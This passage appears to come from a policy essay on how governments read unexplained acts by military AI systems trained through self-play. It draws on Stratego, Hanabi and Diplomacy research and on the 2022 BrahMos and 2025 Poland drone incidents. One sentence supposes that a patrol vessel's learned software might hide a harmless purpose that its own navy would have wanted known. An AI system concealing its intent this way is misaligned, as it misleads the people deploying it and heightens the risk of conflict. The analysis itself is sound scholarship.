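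In the board game Stratego, each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces, revealing a piece's rank only when it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned the game by self-play and won 42 of 50 ranked games on a website popular with strong players. In one game, it chased an opponent's 8 with an unidentified piece, as if the piece were a 10, the highest rank. The opponent sent a Spy, which can defeat a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy because the piece was a Scout. Another time, DeepNash moved its real 10, and the opponent took this for a bluff, attacked with an 8 and lost it. DeepNash also declined to capture a 6 with its 9, probably because the fight would have revealed the 9.

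Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "bluffing" and "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way. DeepNash did not search ahead, and it had no separate component for estimating the opponent's hidden pieces. It had learned which moves tend to win, and misleading moves often do. On Dennett's view, DeepNash was bluffing if assuming so helps an opponent predict its moves. To apply the behavioural test, someone would have to replay the position against an opponent who could not be fooled and see whether DeepNash still chased the 8.

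*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego better than any human. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Before each move, it generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out its candidate moves up to 40 turns ahead, and uses the results to adjust the probability of each move. It then picks a move at random according to those probabilities, so even its developers, with full access to the program, could not be sure of its move beforehand.

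Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for patterns between games. He won only once, which suggests that studying such a player does not easily remove the uncertainty, although 20 games against one person is a small sample. Training Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars, so smaller states could afford to build systems that play this way, but they would need a fast and accurate simulator of the task.

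Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that when Libratus won, Frank Pfenning, the head of the university's computer science department, named military strategy as a possible use for such a program. But poker and two-player Stratego are zero-sum, meaning that one player gains whatever the other loses, so neither benefits from being understood. In a crisis, however, both governments may want to avoid a war. The navy that sent the patrol vessel would have been glad for the captain to know that it was only passing through, but if the vessel's software had learned in simulated combat, it might have learned to hide that.

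### Whether only the state's intent matters

One could argue that a patrol vessel, like a torpedo, has no purposes of its own. On this view, the government that sent it must answer for what it does, so officials should ask what that government wants and leave the question of whether the machine has intent to philosophers.

This is largely right as an account of responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner separate blame from intention, so an agent can be to blame for something it did not intend. They give the example of a drunk driver who thought an accident unlikely, and they judge him by the probability he should have assigned to one, whatever he believed. A government that sends out a poorly tested vessel is in much the same position. Their measure of blame, which doesn't depend on the vessel's intentions, compares how likely the harm was with how likely it would have been under a different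 choice, and is lower if that choice would have been costly.

The reply also makes practical sense, because officials can apply the intentional stance to the government, and they know far more about the government than about the machine.

But knowing who is responsible does not tell the captain whether the vessel will turn aside. Officials also learn less about a government's purpose from a manoeuvre that the government did not choose. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival wants an incident. If people were steering the vessel, a government that wanted an incident might order the manoeuvre in 30 per cent of encounters, and a peaceful one in 3 per cent. Seeing it would raise the officials' estimate to about 53 per cent. If the software chooses the manoeuvre, it might do so in 30 per cent of encounters under the hostile government and 20 per cent under the peaceful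 one. Seeing it would then raise the estimate only to about 14 per cent, so officials who reasoned as though people were steering would be far too suspicious.

Deployers can fail to foresee a manoeuvre for different reasons. The researchers who trained the CoinRun program did not know what it had learned until they moved the coin. The patrol vessel's developers might have seen close passes in simulation and never told the navy. If the system randomises, as Ataraxos does, the navy could know that the vessel will make a close approach on one patrol in 20 but not which one. The navy would then have accepted the risk of close approaches and could fairly be held to account for any that happened, even though its officers would not have expected one on that particular patrol.

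A government may also adopt a purpose after the event. If the warship backs away, officials who had never thought of the manoeuvre may like the result and order more such approaches. The captain who feared an attempt to drive the warship out of the strait would have been wrong about the first approach and right about the second, even if the two looked identical on radar.

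## Signals, conventions and strategies learned without them

The warship's captain could also ask whether anyone meant the vessel's turn as a message. Governments that distrust each other's words often communicate through what their forces do. The argument's fourth premise is that a manoeuvre learned by self-play carries no message in a convention both sides share.

### How states read one another's acts

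In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described tacit bargaining, in which opponents settle on limits through their actions, without negotiating. One of his examples was poison gas, which neither Germany nor the Western Allies used on the battlefield in the Second World War. Each side could see whether the other was keeping to "no gas", while a limit of "some gas" would have required negotiation over how much and where.

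A limit like this is a focal point, a choice that stands out to both sides for reasons they share. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, recall Schelling's puzzle about two friends who lose each other in New York and must guess where and when to meet. Most people Schelling asked chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The puzzle gives no reason to prefer the station, but people choose it because they know the city and expect the other person to know it too. A system that has learned only from a simulator lacks this shared background knowledge.

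The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal depends on a shared understanding of what it means, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers take as evidence because they think the actor could not or would not fake it. In October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister assured President Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive, which was a signal. Kennedy had already seen aerial photographs of the missile sites, and he treated those as an index.

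James Fearon, another political scientist, asked how a government with a reason to bluff can make a threat believable. His answer was a costly signal, one that a bluffer would be unwilling to send. The signal can be costly to send, such as moving an army to a border, or costly only if the leader later backs down. In *Out of the Loop*, a study of nuclear threats, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe the second method as tying one's own hands, since voters may punish a leader who makes a public threat and then drops it. Kennedy did this when he demanded on television that the missiles leave Cuba.

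The patrol vessel's turn fits none of these ideas well. Nobody meant it as a signal, and it used only a little fuel. Treating it as an index could badly mislead the captain, because a full-speed approach is much stronger evidence of hostility when sailors are steering than when software is. Interpreting an index correctly depends on having a good theory of the actor, and a theory about sailors does not carry over to the software. Some physical evidence is still useful. A vessel with no weapons on board can't open fire, however it was trained, though it could still ram.

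### Why a duel needs no conventions

Self-play gives a system no reason to learn human conventions, and in some games it doesn't need them. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, or games of pure conflict. Suppose two laboratories separately train systems for such a game. One arrives at the strategies x and y for the two sides, and the other at x′ and y′. Each pair is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. If u stands for the first player's winnings, which are also the second player's losses, then

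u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′)

The first step holds because x is a best reply to y, and the second because y′ minimizes the second player's losses against x′. Swapping the two pairs gives the same inequalities in the other direction, so all these values are equal. A player who learned x′ in one laboratory can therefore face an opponent who learned y in the other without doing any worse. Real programs only approximate an equilibrium, so they can still have weaknesses like KataGo's.

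The proof no longer holds once the players have something to gain together. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives a small game that could describe two vessels meeting head-on. Both vessels receive the same score, shown in the table.

| | Other turns right | Other turns left | Other stops |
|---|---|---|---|
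| **Turn right** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Turn left** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Stop** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A system training against itself will learn either that both vessels should turn right or that both should turn left. Either rule scores 2 in self-play. If half of all systems learn each rule, two systems trained separately will score 2 half the time and −2 the other half. Their average is 0, which is less than they would have scored by stopping.

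Real ships can resolve this because the international collision regulations tell both vessels to turn to starboard. But that rule comes from outside the game, so if the developers leave it out of the simulator, the scoring won't favour turning to starboard.

In a crisis, each government wants the other to give way, but would rather give way itself than go to war. The two have to coordinate as well as compete, so the guarantee for games of pure conflict does not apply to them.

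### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. A single unit usually can't dislodge a defender, so an attacker needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and have to guess what their neighbours will do.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program, DORA, on this game by self-play, without any human games. They first tried the method on a two-player version, France against Austria, which is purely competitive. DORA played 26 games against five leading players, who could practise against it beforehand without limit. Its average score was 78 per cent after a correction for luck, and 87 per cent before. A program trained specially to exploit DORA won about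 90 per cent of their games, but none of the five people came out ahead.

In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. If all seven played equally well, the lone program would score one-seventh, or 14.3 per cent. SearchBot, the main opponent, was an earlier program that had learned from human games.

| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's score |
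|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |

Neither SearchBot nor DORA scored above 14.3 per cent when surrounded by copies of the other, as the better program of each pair should have done if skill alone decided these games. The two DORA runs are the clearest evidence that something besides skill mattered, because they used the same method and differed only in the random numbers they started from. One may have been a little stronger, but that can't explain why each did badly among copies of the other.

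Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the outsider program's poor results to the need for players to coordinate their orders. Suppose two neighbours both want to take a province from a third player. They succeed if one attacks and the other supports. If both attack, they block each other, and if both support, neither moves. Six programs from one training run have learned the same convention for who does what, but the outsider hasn't, so its orders could be sensible on their own and still fail.

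Even a program that starts with human habits can lose some of them. The researchers also trained a program that learned its first strategy from human games and then improved through self-play. Against six SearchBots, it scored 36.3 per cent after 50,000 training updates, far above an equal one-seventh share, but only 28.4 per cent after 300,000. No people played in the seven-player tests, so the evidence about human conventions is indirect and comes from programs that learned to imitate people.

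### One hint with two meanings

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, and together they try to lay out five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can spend a token to point out all the cards of one colour, or of one number, in a partner's hand. A hint reveals little by itself, so good teams agree on what else it means.

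*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, reported that learning programs from separate training runs scored only slightly more than zero together. Hu and colleagues then tested 12 versions of a leading self-play program. They averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves, but 2.52 in cross-play, where a program has a partner it did not train with. One program used a hint about a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a partner from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second.

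Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the names of the colours differently for each player during training. An agreement that red means "discard" no longer works if the partner may see red as blue, so the program learns to rely on hints that still work after the shuffle. In the game of the two vessels, a system that couldn't count on its partner having the same left and right would learn to stop.

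Forkel and colleagues later got an even better result by changing the entropy coefficient in an ordinary training method. This setting controls how much a program is rewarded for varying its choices, and that variety stops it from settling early on an arbitrary code. The table gives average scores for both methods.

| Training | Players | With its training partners | With separately trained partners |
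|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (Hu and colleagues) | 2 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| The same, with Other-Play | 2 | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play plus practice at judging which cards are playable | 2 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Low entropy coefficient (Forkel and colleagues) | 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| High entropy coefficient | 2 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| Low entropy coefficient | 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| High entropy coefficient | 5 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

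Self-play therefore doesn't have to end in a private code, but the high setting did not help in every game. In Yokai, another cooperative game, it closed the gap only when it was so high that the programs could hardly learn to play.

Forkel and colleagues discuss a toy example that shows why. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off without losing points, lose 3 points to show Bob the animal, or give up and take 1 point. Bob earns 10 points for naming the animal correctly and loses 10 for naming it incorrectly. Agents trained by ordinary self-play develop a code for the light, which earns 10 with a partner that has learned the same code and −10 with one that has learned the opposite. Showing the animal earns 7 with any sensible partner. In Jervis's terms, the light is a signal and the animal is an index. With a high entropy coefficient, Alice learns to show the animal.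 But if she loses 8 points for showing it, she learns to give up instead, because Bob still guesses randomly too often during training for showing it to be worthwhile.

How well separately built systems can understand one another depends on what their builders have agreed on. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, compared 11 versions of Other-Play in Yokai that differed in their code and settings. Programs of the same version averaged 4.89 points with each other, and programs of different versions averaged 4.85, so the differences hardly mattered. But all of them used Other-Play. Two rival militaries would have to choose compatible training methods, and neither has much reason to if it is training for combat.

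### People as partners

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two programs. The members averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play program and 9.15 with a self-play program. The self-play program averaged 20.99 with other versions of itself that differed only in their random starting numbers, so machines can share conventions with one another that people do not share. If two countries' drones learned to avoid each other smoothly, the officials watching them might still not understand how the drones did it.

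A program can score well with human partners and still be hard for them to predict. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with Other-Play, a learned program, and three with SmartBot, which follows rules written by a person. The scores did not differ significantly, but the participants clearly preferred SmartBot. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that participants found the learned partner unpredictable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well.

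In a larger experiment by the same team, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two programs from a set of eight. This time, some learned programs were among the best-rated partners. These were trained with off-belief learning, which starts with a player that takes a hint to mean only what it literally reveals. People therefore had difficulty with the earlier program because of how it had learned, not simply because it had learned.

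Participants could also press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses made after the program played a card, 43 per cent followed a card already known to be unplayable. Siu and colleagues suggest that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 could damage trust in the same way. They did not test this, and the button recorded irritation with a partner rather than fear of an enemy.

### From the card table to a crisis

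These games make the problem look worse than it is in a crisis because they restrict communication. No-press Diplomacy forbids messages and Hanabi limits them, whereas governments can telephone each other. If a counterpart explains that a vessel is following a tanker, a crisis manager who believes the explanation doesn't need to infer the vessel's purpose from its movements.

The understandings that matter most in a crisis are also simpler than a support order in Diplomacy. Schelling's limits worked because anyone could see whether the other side was keeping them. If a drone never crosses a border, the rival's officials can see that without knowing how it was trained, and its developers can program the limit in directly. Subtler conventions are at greater risk. A pilot signals another aircraft to follow by flying alongside it and rocking the wings. Training a machine only to win simulated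 fights would not teach it this signal or keep it from making a similar movement by chance.

People can also adapt to an unfamiliar partner. In the 2021 experiment, scores rose in the second set of games regardless of which program people played with second, although some of the gain may have come from getting used to Hanabi. Two navies that meet every week could similarly get used to each other's machines, but not to a manoeuvre they have never seen.

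In another respect, the danger is greater between rival states than in these games. Hanabi players know that their partner wants them to succeed, and they still misread hints. Officials facing a rival have no such assurance, and they expect its forces to be sending messages. The lack of a shared convention does the most harm when one side believes there is one. For example, if a drone stops exactly at the edge of a country's airspace because of a fuel calculation, officials may see a deliberate warning and respond to it.

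So the fourth premise is largely right about the details of how such a machine moves, unless its developers have taught it the relevant conventions. It is much weaker for choices governments make in advance, such as where the machine may go and what weapons it carries, because governments can still use those choices to send signals.

### Reading the decision to delegate

One of those choices is how much to leave to the machine. Schelling compared nuclear threats to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a government could make a similar commitment by handing a nuclear launch decision to a computer, which would carry out the threat however terrible the consequences. The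 Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as Dead Hand, though a person still had to give the final order.

They tested the idea with a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version he decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect such an attack.

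The first experiment, with 800 members of the British public, gave the clearest result. People who read the automated version put the chance of a nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other version, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11 per cent of the other group.

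A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, 117 British MPs thought the two threats about equally likely to end in a nuclear strike (39.1 per cent for the automated one and 38.5 per cent for the other). Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

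The experiments support the view that people can interpret a decision to delegate to a machine, but they made this easy. In the scenario, Putin announced the system, and British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that it was switched on. Outside an experiment, officials may not know whether software or a person is steering a drone, and a rival can lie about it. The threat also followed a rule that anyone could understand, which was that the computer would launch if NATO took a specified action. A strategy learned by self-play may not reduce to a rule that a government could announce, and the government's own officers may be unable to say what the machine will do next.

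A government could still use its ignorance of what its own AI systems will do as a threat. Schelling imagined two climbers roped together, one of whom moves closer to the edge to frighten the other. The risk of slipping is frightening enough that the climber doesn't have to threaten to jump. Similarly, a state could send unpredictable drones into a strait and warn everyone that it can't guarantee what they will do. Its rival would understand that it was supposed to stay away. But if one of the drones then turned towards a warship, the warning would not help the captain tell whether the drone was attacking.

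## Hostile act, accident or neither: how governments have judged unexplained acts

A captain who can't tell what an approaching drone is doing still has to decide how to treat it. The argument's fifth premise is that observers in this position assume hostility or malfunction and act accordingly. The closest historical evidence comes from uncrewed weapons that ended up where nobody expected them. These weapons flew programmed routes and had not learned by self-play, so they show how governments judge unexplained acts in general.

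### Two ways to misread an act

A false alarm occurs when an official mistakes an act without hostile purpose for an attack. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A false alarm can also start a fight that neither government wanted.

A false reassurance occurs when an official mistakes a deliberate act for a fault. It leaves the victim unprepared and lets the rival repeat the act. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Iranian engineers apparently blamed faulty equipment and kept replacing broken machines until security researchers identified the worm in 2010.

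Some acts are neither attacks nor faults. The patrol vessel that turned towards a warship to pass behind its stern was working properly and was not attacking. A captain who mistook the turn for the result of a jammed rudder, rather than for an attack, would probably just steer clear.

The costs of the two errors determine how sure an official needs to be before hitting back. Let p be the chance that an act is an attack, F the harm done by hitting back at something harmless, and M the harm suffered by not hitting back at a real attack. Hitting back does less harm on average when

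p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

Suppose F is 100. If the harm from waiting through a real attack would be only 25, the official should be more than 80 per cent sure before hitting back. If the harm would be 400, because the attack might destroy the ability to reply, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. An official could then hit back while believing that an accident was almost four times as likely as an attack. A violent response therefore doesn't prove that anyone assumed hostility. Officials can also do something in between, such as putting forces on alert and asking the rival for an explanation.

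### Why officials see a plan

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments tend to see a rival as more centralised and deliberate than it is. They see what the rival does but not the confused orders, local initiatives and quarrels between departments behind it. If they look for a plan that explains the rival's acts, they can usually find one. Jervis also thought officials overestimate how far those acts are aimed at them.

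Psychologists have found that people make a related mistake, called the attribution error, when they judge individuals. They tend to explain what others do by their character and give too little weight to their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimated the writer's real opinion of him on a scale from 10 (least favourable) to 70 (most favourable). When the students believed that the writer had chosen which side to argue, their estimates averaged about 60 for the essay supporting Castro and 17 for the one opposing him. When they knew that someone else had assigned the side, the averages were still about 44 and 23.

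The gap between the averages halved, so the students did allow for circumstances. But they didn't allow enough, because an assigned essay is almost no evidence of its writer's opinion. Officials who learn that a rival's missile crew made a mistake might likewise become less suspicious, but not as much as they should. But officials have advisers and intelligence reports that students lack, so the experiment can't show how large their error would be.

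Both habits would lead officials to look for a decision in the rival's capital when a learning machine had chosen the manoeuvre by itself.

### An Indian missile lands in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, at 18:43:43 local time, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object 104 kilometres inside India. It flew south-west, turned north-west towards Pakistan, crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs this timeline from official statements and concludes the object was very probably a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. Pakistani officers had about three minutes before it reached the border and less than four more before it crashed. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, early reports said a private aircraft had crashed.

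Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down, and its officials later explained that peacetime measures differ from those in a war or a crisis. Afterwards, Pakistan's air defence centre suspended all flights for nearly six hours. It also reportedly put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March.

Pakistan may have come close to retaliating. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed people who said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch* cites accounts that Pakistan considered retaliating until it found no meaningful damage at the crash site. If the second account is right, the decision depended partly on where the missile happened to land.

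The next day Pakistan's military spokesman told reporters that the missile was "certainly unarmed". According to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*, he said he was not attributing any intention to India and was leaving India to explain the incident.

India said nothing in public until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Its air force had moved to shut down the missile systems to prevent further launches, but, according to Bloomberg News, nobody used the hotline between the two armies. Indian sources told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that India had informed the Pakistani authorities long before the spokesman's briefing, but Pakistan says India had not.

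Indian officials then changed their explanation to human error. The Federation of American Scientists points out that India had a commercial reason to prefer this explanation. It had just agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and a careless crew is less damaging to exports than a faulty missile. In August 2022 the government dismissed three air force officers. In 2024 the air force told a court that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024).

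Pakistan never accepted that the matter was closed. In a statement on 12 March, its Press Information Department called India's account "simplistic", demanded a joint investigation and asked whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile. The last question doesn't fit Jervis's pattern, because Pakistan was considering that India might be less centralised than it appeared. The Pakistani analyst Atia Ali Kazmi later came closer to the pattern, ruling out a true accident and arguing that the launch was either careless or deliberate.

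### The clues that pointed to an accident

Frank O'Donnell, a specialist on nuclear risk in South Asia, suggests how Pakistan could have judged the launch accidental. In South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* (2022), he points out that India fired only one missile, apparently without a warhead, and that there were no matching troop movements or intercepted messages. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reasoned similarly in 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He thought a real first strike would involve far more, and reported a malfunction.

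O'Donnell also infers that Pakistan was watching the launch site closely, because it published the exact time and place of the launch. But the Federation of American Scientists finds that the place was probably wrong. The missile seems to have come from near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan said it first detected the missile. At close to three times the speed of sound, the missile would have covered that distance in about three minutes. Pakistan may therefore have missed the launch, and probably no one there saw whether the missile carried a warhead before it crashed.

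The other clues would help less with an unfamiliar manoeuvre by a learning machine. If a single drone behaves strangely while the rest of the rival's forces stay quiet, it is probably not the start of a large attack. But the behaviour could still be a fault, a harmless plan or a deliberate test of the defences. A warship's captain could also lose the ship to a single drone, and so would be less reassured by an isolated act than Pakistan's generals were.

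The clues worked in 2022 partly because the two countries were not in a crisis. In February 2019, after both sides had carried out air strikes, Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, and India reportedly threatened to attack with missiles if he was harmed. A stray missile that week would have looked like India carrying out its threat. India's government later told a court that the 2022 launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The government was defending its dismissal of one of the officers, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

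### Nineteen drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 400 drones, and some crossed into Poland. The next morning Prime Minister Donald Tusk told the Polish parliament that the military had recorded 19 intrusions over about seven hours, and that many of the drones had come directly from Belarus. Polish and allied aircraft had shot down three or four that they considered dangerous.

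Within hours, the Polish government called the incursion deliberate. Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on targets in Poland and offered to consult Poland's defence ministry. Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course and that it had warned Poland they were coming. Poland's senior general confirmed the warning. President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, and Tusk publicly contradicted him.

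Radosław Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister, argued that one or two drones might stray because of a malfunction, but not 19. This is a good argument if each drone strayed independently. For example, if one drone in 100 strays, an attack with 400 should produce about four strays, and 19 would be very unlikely. But jamming along a shared route can divert a whole group at once, just as AlphaGo's errors came in a run. The first drones that investigators recovered carried no explosives. That makes an attempt to destroy something in Poland less likely, but the drones could still have been either a deliberate test of the defences or a group of decoys that strayed.

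NATO acted before its members agreed on an explanation. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can invoke when it feels threatened. On 12 September NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to bring more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, called the incursion reckless whether or not Russia had intended it. More air defence made sense under either explanation, since Poland would have to stop stray drones as well as ones sent to test its defences. A strike on Russia would have made sense only if the incursion was deliberate, and no member launched one.

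Even this limited response carried risks. The Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that a missile from a Polish fighter, not a drone, had damaged a house in the village of Wyryki that night.

Neither case fits the fifth premise well. Pakistan went on alert and asked for an explanation without assuming one. Poland assumed a hostile purpose, but it and its allies chose measures that would also have suited an accident. Both countries had time to respond this way because the first intrusion in each case did little damage.

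### When a denial calms the public

Leaders who would rather not fight may find ambiguity useful. The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* reports the full results of three survey experiments on nominally covert acts, which a government denies despite plain evidence that it was responsible. American participants read that warships had attacked US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two. In one version the accused government claimed responsibility, and in the other it denied any involvement. Participants then rated public condemnation, sanctions, air strikes and war as responses, and the researchers combined the ratings into a scale from 0 to 100.

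| Accused country and evidence | Participants | Change in support for escalation after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, identified by independent observers | 954 | −13.7 points |
| Qatar, identified by independent observers | 477 | −20.4 points |
| Iran, with witnesses, satellite images and intelligence | 492 | −3.0 points |

In the first experiment, support for air strikes fell by 22 per cent and support for war by 19 per cent. Qatar's denial calmed people more than Iran's, probably because they found it easier to believe a friendlier country. When the evidence against Iran was much stronger, the effect shrank, possibly to zero. An earlier experiment by Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon, about an explosion at a NATO base, had found no significant effect.

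The researchers also estimated why denials worked. In the first experiment, doubt about who had attacked accounted for about a third of the fall in support for escalation, less concern about America's reputation for about a fifth, and feeling less insulted for a tenth. In a stricter analysis that allowed the three reasons to influence one another, doubt's share fell to about a fifth. Reputation matters because an open attack is a dare, and a country that ignores a dare looks weak. A government that denies an attack, even unconvincingly, is not daring anyone to respond.

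A government explaining a strange manoeuvre by its drone would admit that the drone was its own but deny intending the act. Doubt about who was responsible, the biggest factor in the first two experiments, would then hardly matter. The point about reputation should still apply, since an accident isn't a challenge, but these experiments did not test it. They also measured what members of the public wanted, and officials with better intelligence might be harder to persuade.

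### Cadets and deniable attacks

Future officers may not simply hold back when an act is ambiguous. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy how the United States should respond to an attack in Somalia that killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either armed or a cyberattack, and the attacker was the Iranian army, a group sponsored by Iran, or a group with no named sponsor.

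Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it answered a cyberattack with armed force, or an attack by a group with an attack on its sponsor. By this measure, 41 per cent of the cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5 per cent after an armed one. Part of the difference comes from the measure itself, because no response to an armed attack by a state can count as escalation. To check for this, they calculated how often cadets would escalate if they chose at random. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 54 per cent escalated, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance.

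When the Iranian army was the attacker, 27 per cent of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran, compared with only 7 per cent when the attacker was a group sponsored by Iran, although most cadets believed the group had strong ties to Iran. Many cadets wrote that they wanted to punish the attackers without starting a larger war.

A drone acting on its own resembles a sponsored group in that its government can deny ordering the act. If officials reason like these cadets, they might shoot down the drone and leave its base alone. That would keep the response small, but a government that had sent the drone on a harmless patrol might regard losing it as the first attack. The comparison is imperfect because the rival built the drone and probably has more control over it than it would over a group of insurgents.

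### When doubt gives leaders a way out

Leaders can treat an unexplained act as a possible accident when waiting carries little risk. In nuclear strategy, that risk depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz argues that AI's effect on stability depends mainly on how confident governments are in this ability. A confident government has little reason to use unreliable software to speed up its nuclear forces, but one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may be more tempted. Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as possible examples of the latter.

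His argument is about what governments will build, but the same confidence should affect how they respond to an ambiguous act. In the formula for hitting back, a secure second strike lowers M, the harm from waiting through a real attack, which raises the certainty officials need before they respond. A government with a secure second strike can wait if a strange drone appears near a fishing ground. Waiting will seem much more dangerous if the drone appears near the base of the country's only missile submarines, where officials may fear that it is locating the submarines for a strike.

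Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make such strikes easy, since a mobile missile launcher can move after a drone finds it and before a weapon arrives. Officials who disagree could still panic. He also expects faster warfare to push decision-makers from careful thought towards quick intuition.

A secure nuclear force doesn't help the warship's captain, whose own ship is at risk. It may help the captain's government afterwards by giving it time to investigate before deciding whether to retaliate. Deaths make it harder to wait, because leaders then have to answer to the public for any delay. A crisis that is already under way also makes it harder. In the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, India fired a BrahMos at the Nur Khan airbase near Rawalpindi, and nobody was going to take the missile for a maintenance error in the middle of the fighting. OHeraldo's *Moment of Crisis*, an Indian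 newspaper report, quotes Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, as saying that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile was nuclear.

The rival also has to offer an explanation that officials can accept. Horowitz notes that it is hard to show a software failure was an accident. India could at least point to a connector its crew had left attached. If a learning system made a close pass because its training favoured close passes, its owners might find no malfunction to point to.

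The approach might also happen again. If officials mistook a learned behavior for a malfunction and sincerely reported it as one, their government would look dishonest after the third approach.

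## War games and experiments on reading a rival's machine

To test the fifth premise directly, researchers would show crisis managers an unfamiliar manoeuvre by a system trained through self-play, ask them to explain it, and record what they did next. The incidents in Pakistan and Poland did not provide such a test, and neither do the best-known war games and experiments on military AI. In some of the games and experiments, participants learn that a rival uses AI, or that its AI has killed people by accident. In others, AI systems play the leaders.

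In a simple direct test, researchers could show all participants the same radar track of a vessel turning towards a warship, but tell half that a crew was steering and half that software was. The premise would gain support if the people who believed software was steering more often interpreted the turn as an attack or a fault, and more often opened fire.

### Machines that respond before anyone can interpret

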